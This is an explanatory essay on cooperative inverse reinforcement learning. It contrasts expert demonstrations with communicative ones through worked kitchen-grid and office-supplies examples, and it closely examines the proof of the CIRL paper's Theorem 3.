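# Communicative and Expert Demonstrations in Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning

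## What does learning from demonstration assume about the demonstrator?

Learning from demonstration means teaching a machine a task by performing it in front of the machine, instead of writing the task down as a program or a formula. It appeals to engineers because people can often do what they cannot specify. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used highway driving as their example. A driver weighs the distance to the car ahead against speed, choice of lane and many other factors. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they did not believe they could state the weights. People who teach a young adult to drive also show how it is done instead of trying to state the weights.

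In an expert demonstration, a person performs a task as well as possible, exactly as she would if she were alone, while in a communicative demonstration she chooses what to do by considering what the machine will infer and how it will then act. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) made this distinction precise with a model called CIRL, a game in which a teacher knows what she wants, a learner has to infer it, and both receive the same reward. The game grew out of an older theory of how behaviour reveals preferences, and out of dissatisfaction with what that theory assumes about the demonstrator.

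### From reward to behaviour and back

Picture a kitchen floor of nine tiles, three by three. A person stands on the bottom-left tile. There is a mug on the top-left tile, two steps north of her, and a plate on the bottom-right tile, two steps east. A *state* is the situation at one moment: here, the tile she stands on and what she has picked up so far. An *action* is something she can do in that state, either a step to a neighbouring tile or stopping, which ends the task. The *reward* is a number for what happens, and it encodes what she wants. Say she gets 4 points for the mug, nothing for the plate, and loses 1 point for every step. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy is one that earns the most reward in total. Researchers call the whole arrangement a Markov decision process. (They usually also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, which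 a task this short can do without.)

The optimal policy here is to walk north twice, take the mug and stop, for 4 − 2 = 2 points. The value of an action, written Q* in the literature, is the total she can still earn if she takes that action now and acts optimally from then on. At the start, north has a value of 2. East has a value of 0, because reaching the mug then takes four steps in all. Stopping at once also has a value of 0.

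Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses this calculation. The observer knows the floor plan, sees the steps, and must infer the points. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) treats this as an application of Bayes' rule. The observer begins with a belief, which assigns a probability to each candidate reward. For each candidate, it computes how probable the person's action would be if that candidate were true, multiplies this by the candidate's prior probability, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

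The computation in the middle needs a model of how people choose. If the model allowed no mistakes, a single misstep would rule out the true reward for good. Ramachandran and Amir therefore assume that better actions are more likely without being certain:

P(action | state, θ) = exp(β · Q*(state, action; θ)) / sum of exp(β · Q*) over all available actions

Here θ is the reward parameter, the number or list of numbers that specifies what the person wants. β measures how reliably she picks the better action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always chooses the best action. Someone who follows this rule is *Boltzmann-rational*.

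The observer considers two candidate reward functions, each with a prior probability of one half. One gives 4 points for the mug and none for the plate, and the other gives 4 points for the plate and none for the mug. The demonstrator takes one step north, and the observer assumes β = 1.

| Candidate | Value of north | Value of east | Value of stopping | Probability of north | Belief after the step |
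|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants the mug | 2 | 0 | 0 | e² / (e² + 1 + 1) ≈ 0.79 | 0.88 |
| She wants the plate | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 / (e² + 1 + 1) ≈ 0.11 | 0.12 |

A second step north raises the belief in the mug to 0.99. But this result depends heavily on the value of β that the observer assumes for the person. With β = 0.1, the first step would have raised the belief only from 0.50 to 0.55, while with β = 3 that step alone would have made the observer almost certain.

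Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that two different explanations of why people choose this way lead to the same formula. Economists assume that a person always picks the option she values most, but that random shocks only she can see affect the value of each option. Machine learning researchers usually assume instead that she gets a bonus for varying her choices. When the scales of the shocks and the bonus match, the two explanations predict identical behaviour, so no amount of observed behaviour can distinguish them. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the formula as the standard model of human choice in work that trains language models on people's comparisons of outputs.

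### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Suppose the mug is still worth 4 points to her, but the plate is worth 3. Once she has the mug, the plate is four steps away, so fetching it would lose her 4 points and gain her 3. If she acts optimally, she leaves it there, as she would for any plate value below 4. An observer who sees her take two steps north and stop, and assumes this is optimal, can't tell whether she has no interest in plates or would gladly walk two steps to get one.

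The ambiguity is harmless in this kitchen, but it would matter in one with no mug and a plate one step away. There, a helpful machine should fetch the plate for the second person but not for the first.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) called this problem degeneracy and treated it as the central difficulty of the field. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) points out the extreme case, in which a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. Observing the same expert in the same surroundings for longer does not solve the problem. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) notes that the reward stays undetermined even when the observer has perfect information about optimal behaviour.

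The Bayesian method represents the remaining ambiguity as a belief spread over several rewards. Ramachandran and Amir proved that a machine with such a belief does best on average by optimising the mean reward. This is because the total reward for any fixed policy is a linear function of the rewards in each state, so averaging the totals over the belief gives the same result as computing the total from the mean reward.

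### Copying the actions instead

*Behavioural cloning* learns from demonstrations without reference to reward. It fits a rule from states to actions, as one would fit any other predictor to labelled examples. A clone of the person in the kitchen learns to go north from the bottom-left tile and from the tile above it. It has no example to follow on a tile she never visited. If someone moves the mug to the other corner, the clone still goes north, whereas a machine that has inferred the mug's value can plan a new route.

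Abbeel and Ng compared copying an expert's actions with inferring its reward on a 128 by 128 grid, divided into 64 regions, only a few of which had any reward. One of the copying methods repeated the expert's action wherever it had seen the expert before and moved at random elsewhere. Their own algorithm, which inferred a reward, came close to the expert's performance after a handful of demonstrations, far fewer than the copying methods needed. Cloning the expert's actions takes less computation, and *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) grants that it is often sufficient as long as the environment and the incentives stay the same. Cloning can't predict behaviour after they change.

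Abbeel and Ng's algorithm can match an expert's performance at a task without learning what the expert wants. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as being in the right-hand lane or having just hit another car. A policy's total reward is then the weights multiplied by its feature counts, meaning how much of each feature it accumulates over time, with later moments discounted. If the machine's counts are within a small distance ε of the expert's, its total reward is also within ε of the expert's, whatever the true weights are (provided their absolute values sum to at most 1). The machine therefore doesn't need to identify the weights, and Abbeel and Ng say that it may never do so. This guarantee is useful for more of the same task, but it doesn't help in the kitchen without a mug, where success depends on a plate value that the demonstration never revealed.

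### An expert who ignores the observer

Each of these methods needs a premise connecting what the person does to what she wants. Ng and Russell made the strictest assumption, that the observed behaviour is optimal. Abbeel and Ng assumed only that the expert is "trying (without necessarily succeeding)" to maximise the reward. Ramachandran and Amir stated two conditions. The first is that the expert is trying to collect as much reward as possible and is not, for instance, exploring. The second is that her policy is fixed, so it does not change with time or earlier events. Even a skilled demonstrator breaks the second condition if she shows a machine the mug today and, satisfied that it has understood, shows it the plate tomorrow.

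Ziebart and colleagues applied the exponential rule to whole paths instead of single actions, so that a path's probability grows exponentially with its total reward. The two rules give different results when routes share a beginning. For example, if two of three equally good routes share a first stretch, the path rule gives each route a probability of one third, while the action rule gives the separate route a half and the other two a quarter each. Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles in twelve weeks. Its predicted routes overlapped with the real ones for about 79 per cent of the distance on average, against 72 per cent for a predictor that always chose the fastest road.

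The assumption that demonstrators act as if no machine were learning from them is reasonable for the taxi drivers, who had passengers to deliver and no reason to drive in a way that would teach an algorithm. It fits Abbeel and Ng's second experiment less well. One of them drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nasty" style that meant hitting as many cars as possible. The algorithm reproduced all five styles, but the driver knew that a machine would learn from the recording, and the mathematics did not account for that knowledge.

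The omission is visible in the Boltzmann formula above, which contains the state, the available actions and the reward, but no term for what the observer currently believes. The formula therefore cannot represent a person who acts to change that belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the shared premise "demonstration by expert", and they count the noisy models of Ramachandran and Amir and of Ziebart and colleagues as variations on it. Adding noise allows for an expert who makes mistakes, but not for one who is aware of an audience.

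### The coffee lesson

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the problem with this premise using a robot that watches people, infers their reward function by IRL and adopts it as its own. If people's behaviour shows that they want coffee, the robot will seek coffee for itself, which helps nobody. This is easily fixed by giving the robot a permanent objective of maximising the human's reward and letting it use observation to improve its estimate of that reward. When it learns that the human likes coffee, it then has a reason to bring her some.

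The harder problem is that making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it. A person who only wants a cup has no reason to open the cupboard with the backup supplies, or to show what to do when someone leaves the pot on the heating plate. If she wants the robot to manage alone next week, she might do both and explain the steps as she goes. The robot might also ask about the button with the steam symbol, or try making coffee under supervision and get it wrong. Standard IRL doesn't account for any of this, because it treats each of the person's actions as an efficient step towards the goal and has the robot only watch.

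### Incompetence and instruction are different departures

IRL researchers have long known that real demonstrators are not optimal, and current work goes well beyond adding noise. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) do not assume an optimal expert. They specify an upper bound on how far each of several demonstrators falls short of the best possible reward, then keep only the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within their bound.

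Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with twenty portals that carry the traveller elsewhere, where each simulated demonstrator knew how to handle just one portal. They measured error as how far truly optimal behaviour fell short of the maximum under the recovered reward. The average error fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. The error of a maximum-entropy method in the style of Ziebart and colleagues barely fell, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it fitted its reward to the pooled behaviour of demonstrators who could each handle only one portal. However, Kim and colleagues' method needs someone to supply the bounds, which they admit may be unknown in practice.

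This is real progress on learning from incompetent demonstrators. The simulated demonstrators all fell short because they lacked knowledge. The usual noise model, Boltzmann rationality, also represents a kind of incompetence, since *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) describes it as capturing an inability to optimise the true reward. But a teacher who takes a longer route may be able to optimise that reward, because she knows the best route and chooses the longer one for what the learner will infer from it.

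In the earlier example, the mug is worth 4 points to the person and the plate is worth 3. She takes the mug, then walks four steps to the plate, and finishes with 1 point when she could have had 2. A learner that assumes she is an expert concludes that the plate is worth at least 4, which is too high, since otherwise the walk would have lowered her score. A learner that allows for a loss of up to 1 point, following Kim and colleagues, correctly concludes that the plate is worth at least 3, but it treats the lost point as tolerable error and learns nothing from her choice to give it up. A learner that attributes the whole walk to clumsiness barely changes its estimate of the plate's value. In the kitchen with no mug and a plate one step away, it may stay where it is and lose the 2 points that she gave up 1 to secure.

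## How does the game define an expert demonstration and a communicative one?

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning treats the teacher's demonstration in her kitchen and the machine's later work alone in another kitchen as parts of one game, and adds up the points from both. Walking on to the plate can be the teacher's best choice when judged by that total.

### The elements of the game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a CIRL game as a two-player Markov game with identical payoffs, meaning a Markov decision process where two players act and share one reward. The definition has eight elements. The superscripts H and R stand for the human (the teacher) and the robot (the learner).

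| Element | Meaning | In the kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | Which kitchen it is, where the players stand and what they have picked up |
| A^H | The teacher's actions | Step or stop |
| A^R | The learner's actions | Step or stop |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | A step always leads to the neighbouring tile |
| Θ | The possible reward parameters θ | The plate is worth 0, 3 or 5 points |
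| R | The shared reward, which depends on the state, both actions and θ | 4 for the mug, θ for the plate, −1 for each step |
| P₀ | The prior probability of each starting state and θ | 0.8 for a plate worth 0, 0.1 for 3, 0.1 for 5 |
| γ | The discount factor, between 0 and 1 | 1, so later points count in full |

The game begins with a state and a value of θ drawn at random from P₀. The teacher sees θ and the learner does not, but both know P₀. At each time step, they both see the current state, choose their actions simultaneously, receive the same reward and see what the other did. θ never changes during the game. It can be much more complex than a single price. *AssistanceZero* (2025) gives the example of a coding task in which θ is the set of tests a program must pass, and uses an environment with about 10^400 possible values of θ.

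The learner receives the reward but can't use it as evidence, because its policy takes only past states and actions as input. Otherwise, it could find out what a plate is worth by picking one up. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) does let the learner see the reward in a repeated version of the assistance game (the newer name for a CIRL game). However, the preference can change every round, so the learner can't tell from a good score in one round what the teacher will want in the next.

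The teacher's policy takes the same history as input, plus θ. She sees everything the learner sees, so she can work out what it currently believes if she knows how it draws conclusions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that depends on the history only through the current state and the learner's belief.

### A demonstration, then work alone

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat learning from demonstration as a special case of the general game, which they call the apprenticeship game. The players take turns in a learning phase, and then the learner acts alone in a deployment phase. Both players act at every step of the general game, so the apprenticeship game creates turns by making one player's action have no effect while the other moves. The reward from the deployment phase still counts for the teacher, even though she can no longer act.

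In the kitchens, the learning phase is a single demonstration. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the teacher can only fetch the mug and stop, or fetch the mug and then the plate. The learner then acts in the kitchen with no mug and a plate one step away. It can fetch the plate, for θ − 1 points, or stay where it is, for 0.

### The expert, and the learner that expects one

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the expert in two ways. In their formal treatment of the apprenticeship game, she "greedily maximizes immediate reward on her turn". Elsewhere they say that she acts optimally in isolation, as if no robot existed. The two descriptions are equivalent when her whole turn is one action, as in the example about making office supplies that they use for their proof. They differ for longer demonstrations. In the kitchen, a person who cared only about immediate reward would never leave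 the first tile, because a step loses a point and stopping loses nothing. The second description works for both cases, so an expert policy is best understood as one that maximises the total reward of the teacher's own performance.

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) model a human who follows the Boltzmann rule, with values computed as if she were the only player. They call her "solipsistic" because the learner's beliefs don't affect her choices.

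In the first kitchen, fetching only the mug earns 2 points whatever the plate is worth. Fetching both earns θ − 2, which is −2, 1 or 3 points. An expert therefore goes on to fetch the plate only if it is worth 5 points.

Suppose the learner knows it is watching an expert. The expert's policy is fixed, so the learner can treat her as part of the environment, with behaviour that depends on a hidden number. The learner does best by inferring that number from her behaviour with Bayes' rule and then choosing the actions with the highest expected reward. IRL performs this inference, so IRL followed by planning is the learner's best response to an expert, meaning the policy that earns the most reward given the teacher's fixed policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that many IRL algorithms arise in this way, each from a different assumption about that fixed policy.

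In the example, a learner that sees the teacher stop after the mug rules out a plate worth 5. The values 0 and 3 remain, with odds of eight to one in favor of 0, so the plate is worth a third of a point on average and the learner stays where it is. If the teacher goes on to the plate, the learner concludes that the plate is worth 5 and fetches the one in its own kitchen. When the plate is really worth 3, an expert's demonstration leads the learner to miss 2 points. No other interpretation of the demonstration would do better on average, because an expert behaves the same for 0 and 3.

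### The communicative teacher

The teacher can do something about this. Keep the learner's policy fixed and ask which demonstration earns the most over the whole game. Write D for the reward that the teacher collects during the demonstration, and L for the reward that the learner goes on to collect after seeing it (discounted, if γ is below 1). Then:

- an expert chooses the demonstration that maximises D;
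- a communicative teacher chooses the demonstration that maximises D + L.

The communicative policy is thus the teacher's best response to the learner. The learner's belief affects this response through L, because the belief determines what the learner does later. The totals below are for the IRL learner described above.

| Value of the plate | Mug only: D + L | Mug and plate: D + L | Expert's choice | Communicative choice |
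|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 + 0 = 2 | −2 − 1 = −3 | Mug only | Mug only |
| 3 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 | Mug only | Mug and plate |
| 5 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 3 + 4 = 7 | Mug and plate | Mug and plate |

The two policies differ only when the plate is worth 3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a theorem about such differences, using their office-supplies example.

### Teaching as a by-product

Teaching and learning are not objectives in the game, but the shared reward gives the teacher a reason to teach and the learner a reason to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard this as a key property. They contrast the game with an earlier model by Fern and colleagues, in which a machine also helps a person whose goal it does not know. That model treats the person as part of the environment, so it can't represent her incentive to teach.

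This incentive comes only from the learner's later reward. If L is zero, or doesn't depend on the demonstration, the communicative teacher does what the expert does. If each of the learner's points is worth a fraction w of one of the teacher's, the teacher walks to a plate worth 3 only when 1 + 2w > 2, or w > 1/2.

In *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, Cakmak and Lopes (2012) study a teacher whose objective is to inform a learner that uses IRL. Each demonstration rules out some of the possible reward weights, and their algorithm repeatedly picks the demonstration expected to rule out the most. The teacher always follows the optimal policy and chooses only where to start, or which of several equally good paths to show. For example, a traveller reveals that she prefers shaded roads only if she starts where she would take a longer road for the shade. To do as well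 as a learner that saw the chosen demonstrations, one that saw demonstrations from random starting points needed about 16 times as many on two navigation tasks and about 8 times as many on two others.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, reverse the roles, so that the robot moves and a person has to guess its goal. In the fuller account, *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014), the robot reaches for one of two objects and maximises the probability that the observer assigns to the right one, averaged over the movement with more weight on the early part. Its path therefore bends away from the other object. The objective doesn't penalise exaggeration, and Dragan and Srinivasa show that with two goals the optimisation can push the path outward without limit. They therefore cap how far the path can depart from the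 one an observer would expect.

A third approach keeps the task reward and adds a separate reward for informing the observer. In *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020), the demonstrator gets a weighted bonus whenever the observer's belief in the truth increases. If the weight is zero, she just does the task. An earlier model from the same line of work, in *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2016), selects demonstrations only by how well an observer would infer the reward from them.

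These objectives often, but not always, lead to the same behaviour as the game. Cakmak and Lopes's algorithm favours demonstrations that rule out reward weights, even when the difference between those weights would never change what the learner does. A communicative teacher in the game doesn't give up a point for information that the learner will never use.

She may also be willing to leave the learner with a false belief. When the plate is worth 3 and she walks to it, the IRL learner becomes certain that it is worth 5, but still correctly fetches the plate. A teacher rewarded for the learner's belief in the truth would instead stop after the mug, because stopping raises the probability the learner gives the true value from 1/10 to 1/9, while walking to the plate reduces it to zero. Because the teacher shares the learner's reward, she cares about its beliefs only insofar as they affect what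 it does. If the learner later entered a kitchen with a plate four steps away, the false belief would make it lose a point.

### The same movements can belong to either teacher

A person in the first kitchen who fetches the mug and then the plate could be an expert for whom the plate is worth 5, or a communicative teacher for whom it is worth 3. If she stops after the mug, she could again be either. To tell which policy she follows, an observer would need to know what she would have done if θ had been different, and a single demonstration doesn't show that. The definition therefore classifies policies, and a demonstration counts as expert or communicative only because of the policy that produced it.

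A block-building game from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac shows that a teacher can give a communicative demonstration instead of an expert one without losing any reward. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player will add one more. One target shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top, placed in either order. An expert who wants the second shape has two equally good opening moves and chooses between them at random.

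Suppose the learner expects such an expert and considers the two shapes equally likely at first. If the human puts her block at the side, the learner's belief in the first shape rises to 2/3, because an expert who wanted that shape would have no other good move. The learner then puts its own block at the side too, which is wrong if she wanted the second shape. If she puts her block on top, she rules out the first shape, and the learner finishes the second correctly. A communicative teacher who wants the second shape therefore always starts on top, whereas an expert who wants it does so half the time.

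In this example, the definition also fails to separate the two kinds of demonstration. Always starting on top is both a best response to the learner and optimal in isolation, so by the wording of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues the same policy is both expert and communicative. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac avoid this overlap by requiring their expert to choose at random between equally good actions. Similarly, every path that Cakmak and Lopes's teacher shows is optimal, and if all starting places are equally good, an expert would have no reason to prefer one of these paths over another.

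Even doing nothing can be a communicative demonstration. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a cooking task in which the human sometimes waits instead of picking up an ingredient. Waiting would be a poor choice if she were alone, but it is better in the game because picking up an ingredient is more likely to confuse the robot about the recipe.

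### Does a communicative demonstration require an intention to communicate?

In ordinary language, demonstrating something to someone means doing it with the intention that they learn from it. Ho, Cushman and colleagues include this intention in their account, where the demonstrator has goals about the observer's beliefs and both sides can understand that she has them. The game defines demonstrations using only policies and rewards, so its definition applies to anything that acts.

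*Training an Interactive Helper* (2019) provides a test case with two artificial agents, a prime and a helper. The prime's actions depend on which kind of object is good, and the helper has to infer which kind that is. After training, the prime collects the first object if it is good and stands still if it is bad. The helper infers from the prime's lack of movement that the other kind is good, and collects the good objects from then on. Together they earned an average of 9.29 out of a possible 10, and the prime took about 4 actions per episode. On its own, the prime took 29 actions and earned 5.99. The paper says that the prime "intentionally delegates", but its evidence consists of policies and scores. This evidence makes standing still a candidate for a communicative demonstration in the game's sense, but leaves open whether the prime intends anything.

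The definition is broader than the everyday idea because it doesn't require an intent to communicate. A father who ties his shoelaces slowly in front of his daughter out of habit follows a communicative policy if slow tying happens to be the best response to how she learns. The definition is also narrower, because intent is not enough. Ho, Cushman and colleagues mention a cyclist who takes her hands off the handlebars to show a friend that she can balance without them. She means to communicate, but in the game this would be a communicative demonstration only if something the friend did afterwards earned her enough reward to justify it. A teacher who tries to be clear but picks a confusing example also fails to meet the definition, since her choice is not a best response. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues are less strict in practice and call demonstrations "instructive" even when they come from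 an algorithm that only approximates the best response.

I would not treat these mismatches as errors, because the definition does a different job from a psychological one.

### Communicative to whom?

The teacher's best response depends on the learner. If the prior in the kitchen game is changed so that the plate is worth 0 with probability 0.4, 3 with probability 0.5 and 5 with probability 0.1, a learner that sees the teacher stop after the mug now expects the plate to be worth about 1.7 points, and fetches it. The teacher whose plate is worth 3 gets 4 points in total by stopping after the mug and only 3 by walking on. Her communicative demonstration is therefore now identical to the expert's, although her preferences haven't changed.

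The learner's assumptions about the teacher matter as much as its prior. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out that how the learner's belief changes depends on the teacher's entire policy, because an action is evidence of her goal only when compared with what she would have done under other goals. A learner that expected the communicative policy would draw different conclusions from the same walk, and the teacher might then have reason to change her demonstration again.

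The teacher can find her best response only if she knows how the learner will react. Dragan and Srinivasa cap exaggeration because real observers do not always react as the model predicts. Past a certain point, people who watched the robot became less confident about its goal. The reward in a CIRL game also limits exaggeration, since a longer route earns fewer points, but that limit gives no protection if the teacher is wrong about the learner. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues start with players who have no common language and must learn what each other's actions mean by observing them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave open how two independent players would arrive at policies that are best responses to each other.

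## Why is an expert's performance not always the best lesson?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example to prove that the two kinds of demonstration can differ. A teacher and a learner make office supplies, and each acts only once. A paperclip is worth θ to the teacher and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where the reward parameter θ is a number between 0 and 1. The learner initially considers every value of θ equally likely.

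The teacher goes first and can make two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The learner watches, then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. The result depends on the learner making more items when it mixes (100 instead of 90), while the teacher makes two items whatever she chooses.

### What the learner concludes from each demonstration

For the teacher, two staples are worth 2(1 − θ), one of each is worth 1, and two paperclips are worth 2θ. An expert makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. At exactly 0.5, all three options are worth 1, and only then do Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have their expert make one of each.

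Theorem 2 of "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" extends Ramachandran and Amir's result about the mean reward to the deployment phase, where the learner gets no more evidence and so gains nothing by experimenting. In this example, the learner should act as if θ were equal to the mean of its belief. This works because the reward for p paperclips and q staples, θp + (1 − θ)q, is linear in θ. If a paperclip were worth θ², the learner would have to average the reward over its belief instead of using the mean of θ.

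A learner that expects an expert values its options as follows.

| The teacher makes | Learner's belief about θ | Mean | 90 staples | 50 of each | 90 paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | Anywhere from 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 | **67.5** | 50 | 22.5 |
| One of each | Exactly 0.5 | 0.5 | 45 | **50** | 45 |
| Two paperclips | Anywhere from 0.5 to 1 | 0.75 | 22.5 | 50 | **67.5** |

The learner makes more of whatever it saw the teacher make. This serves the teacher well if θ, the weight she puts on paperclips, is 0.1, but not if it is 0.49. At 0.49 she values paperclips and staples almost equally, so she would prefer that the learner make both, which yields ten more items. But she makes two staples, just as a teacher who places no value on paperclips would, so the learner cannot tell the two teachers apart.

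### Where the teacher switches

A teacher who knows how the learner will reply is really choosing between three totals. As Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, puts it in the full proof, she can have 92 staples, 51 of each, or 92 paperclips. These are worth 92(1 − θ), 51 and 92θ. She is indifferent between the staples and the mixture when

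92(1 − θ) = 51, which gives θ = 41/92 ≈ 0.446.

The same calculation for paperclips gives θ = 51/92 ≈ 0.554. Her best response is therefore to make one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92. This interval covers about 11 per cent of the possible values, while the expert makes one of each at only a single value of θ.

*Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2019) works through the case of θ = 0.49, counting points as dollars. The teacher earns $1.02 for two staples, $1.00 for one of each and $0.98 for two paperclips. Two staples earn her the most on her own turn, but the learner then makes 90 more staples, for a total of $46.92. If she makes one of each, she earns 2 cents less but the learner earns $4.10 more, so the total is $51.00, an increase of $4.08.

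For θ below 0.5, making one of each lowers the teacher's own reward by 1 − 2θ and raises the learner's by 90θ − 40. As θ falls, the loss grows and the gain shrinks until they are equal at θ = 41/92. Both are then about 0.11, which is the most reward the teacher ever gives up to teach.

The teacher doesn't always teach when the information would help the learner. With θ known, the learner's best choice would switch to the mixture at 4/9, or about 0.4444, slightly below the teacher's own switching point of 0.4457. Between those two values, she lets it make 90 staples, although she knows that 50 of each would be better, because teaching it would lose more value than the better output would add.

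### The learner has no reason to change its replies

The teacher's choices now violate the learner's assumption that she acts as an expert, under which making one paperclip and one staple means that θ is exactly 0.5. If the learner finds out how she actually chooses, its best responses stay the same. When she makes two staples, it infers that θ is between 0 and 41/92, with a mean of about 0.22. It values 90 staples at 69.9 and 50 of each item at 50, so it still makes 90 staples. When she makes one of each, it infers that θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. The mean is still 0.5, so making 50 of each is still best. By symmetry, it still makes 90 paperclips when she makes two paperclips.

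All three replies stay the same, so the teacher's policy is still a best response to them and the two policies form an equilibrium. Reaching it took one round, in which the learner responded to an expert and the teacher responded to that learner.

In this game, the learner's replies don't depend on what it assumes about the teacher. To illustrate Theorem 2, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a different teacher, who makes two staples when the preference for paperclips is below one third, one of each when it is between one third and two thirds, and two paperclips when it is higher. This teacher is neither an expert nor a best responder. The learner's mean estimates of the preference become 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, and its replies are again the same.

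### How much is the lesson worth?

The gain of $4.08 is for one favourable value of θ. Averaged over all values, the gain is much smaller. The averages follow from the uniform prior, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not report them.

With an expert, the pair gets 92 times the larger of θ and 1 − θ. The larger of the two is 0.75 on average, so the expected total is 69. Teaching adds 92θ − 41 for each θ between 41/92 and 0.5, and the same amount on the other side. The added area is

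2 × ∫ (92θ − 41) dθ from 41/92 to 1/2 = 92 × (5/92)² = 25/92 ≈ 0.27.

| What the learner has to go on | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so it always makes 50 of each | 51.50 |
| An expert demonstration | 69.00 |
| A communicative demonstration | 69.27 |
| The true value of θ | 69.28 |

Teaching improves the average reward by 0.4 per cent. Even in the 11 per cent of cases where the teacher departs from the expert's choice, the average gain is 2.5 points, rising towards 5 as θ approaches 0.5. But if the robot knew θ outright, the pair would average only 5/18, or about 0.28, more than it gets with an expert. The communicative demonstration achieves 98 per cent of that gain with only three actions to choose from, so no other pair of policies could do noticeably better.

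The expert was already a good teacher in this example, so there was little to improve, but that depends on the numbers chosen. If the learner could make 60 of each instead of 50, the expert's total would still average 69, but the teacher would make one of each whenever θ is between 31/92 and 61/92, about a third of all cases. The average gain would then be about 2.4 points, nine times as large as with 50. The difference was larger still in the grid-navigation simulation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran.

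### What Theorem 3 claims

Theorem 3 establishes that in some apprenticeship games, the teacher's best response to an IRL learner is not the expert policy. In symbols, br(br(π^E)) ≠ π^E, where br means "best response" and π^E is the expert policy. One example is enough to prove this, and the office supplies game is that example. The theorem doesn't establish how common such games are, or how much a teacher gains by departing from the expert policy.

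The proof has a weak spot, though I think it can be repaired. An expert makes one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5, which has probability zero under a uniform prior. A learner that expects an expert therefore expects never to see one of each, so its reply in that case doesn't affect its expected reward, and any reply can be part of a best response. If the learner replied with 90 staples, a teacher with θ = 0.49 would get 46.90 by making one of each and 46.92 by making two staples. She would still act like an expert, and so would every other teacher.

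The proof therefore works only if the learner interprets one of each as a sign that θ is 0.5. That is the natural reading, but the definition of a best response doesn't require it. In the public reviews from NIPS (2016), the conference where the paper appeared, one reviewer objects that the proof is not mathematically sound but doesn't name the faulty step.

A little noise in the teacher's choices fixes the problem. If the learner expects a Boltzmann-rational teacher with β = 1, every action has a positive probability. The teacher is most likely to make one of each when θ is near 0.5. After seeing this, the learner's mean for θ is 0.5 by symmetry, so its only best reply is to make 50 of each. After seeing two staples, its mean is about 0.35, so making 90 staples is still best. The learner's replies therefore match the table above, the teacher switches actions at the same two points, and no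 convenient tie-break is needed.

### When the expert is also the best teacher

Another NIPS reviewer asked whether the result arises only because the teacher and the learner have different actions available. In this example, it does. If the learner has the teacher's options, mixing no longer has an advantage for it. The learner then only needs to know which item is worth more, and an expert's choice reveals that. If the teacher has the learner's options instead, an expert makes 90 staples below 4/9, 50 of each up to 5/9, and 90 paperclips above that, so the learner can copy her and always be right.

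The two kinds of demonstration can also differ when both players have the same abilities. In the two kitchens, both players could take the same steps, but the teacher still had a reason to walk to a plate that an expert would have left. The difference there was in where the plates were. In both examples, an expert behaves identically for two values of θ that call for different actions from the learner. If an expert's choices already distinguish all the cases that matter to the learner, a teacher has nothing to add.

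An expert's performance is always the best lesson when the learner will face the same task, from the same starting point and with the same abilities. The expert earns the maximum possible reward during the demonstration, and if the learner copies her, it earns the maximum too. No other demonstration can therefore lead to a higher total reward.

An IRL learner that starts where the expert started will copy her or do something equally good. Her behaviour earns at least as much as any alternative for every θ that the learner still considers possible, and therefore also on average over its belief. In the grid simulation, however, she starts in the middle of the map and the learner later starts at a random place, where her path may be of little use.

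The expert policy can also be the best response because nothing the teacher does will change what the learner makes. Suppose everyone knows from the start that θ lies between 0.4 and 0.6. After an expert makes two staples, the learner's mean for θ is 0.45. It expects 90 staples to be worth 49.5 and 50 of each to be worth 50, so it makes 50 of each. It does the same after the other two demonstrations. The expert policy is therefore a best response to the learner's policy, and the two are in equilibrium, with an expected total of 51.1.

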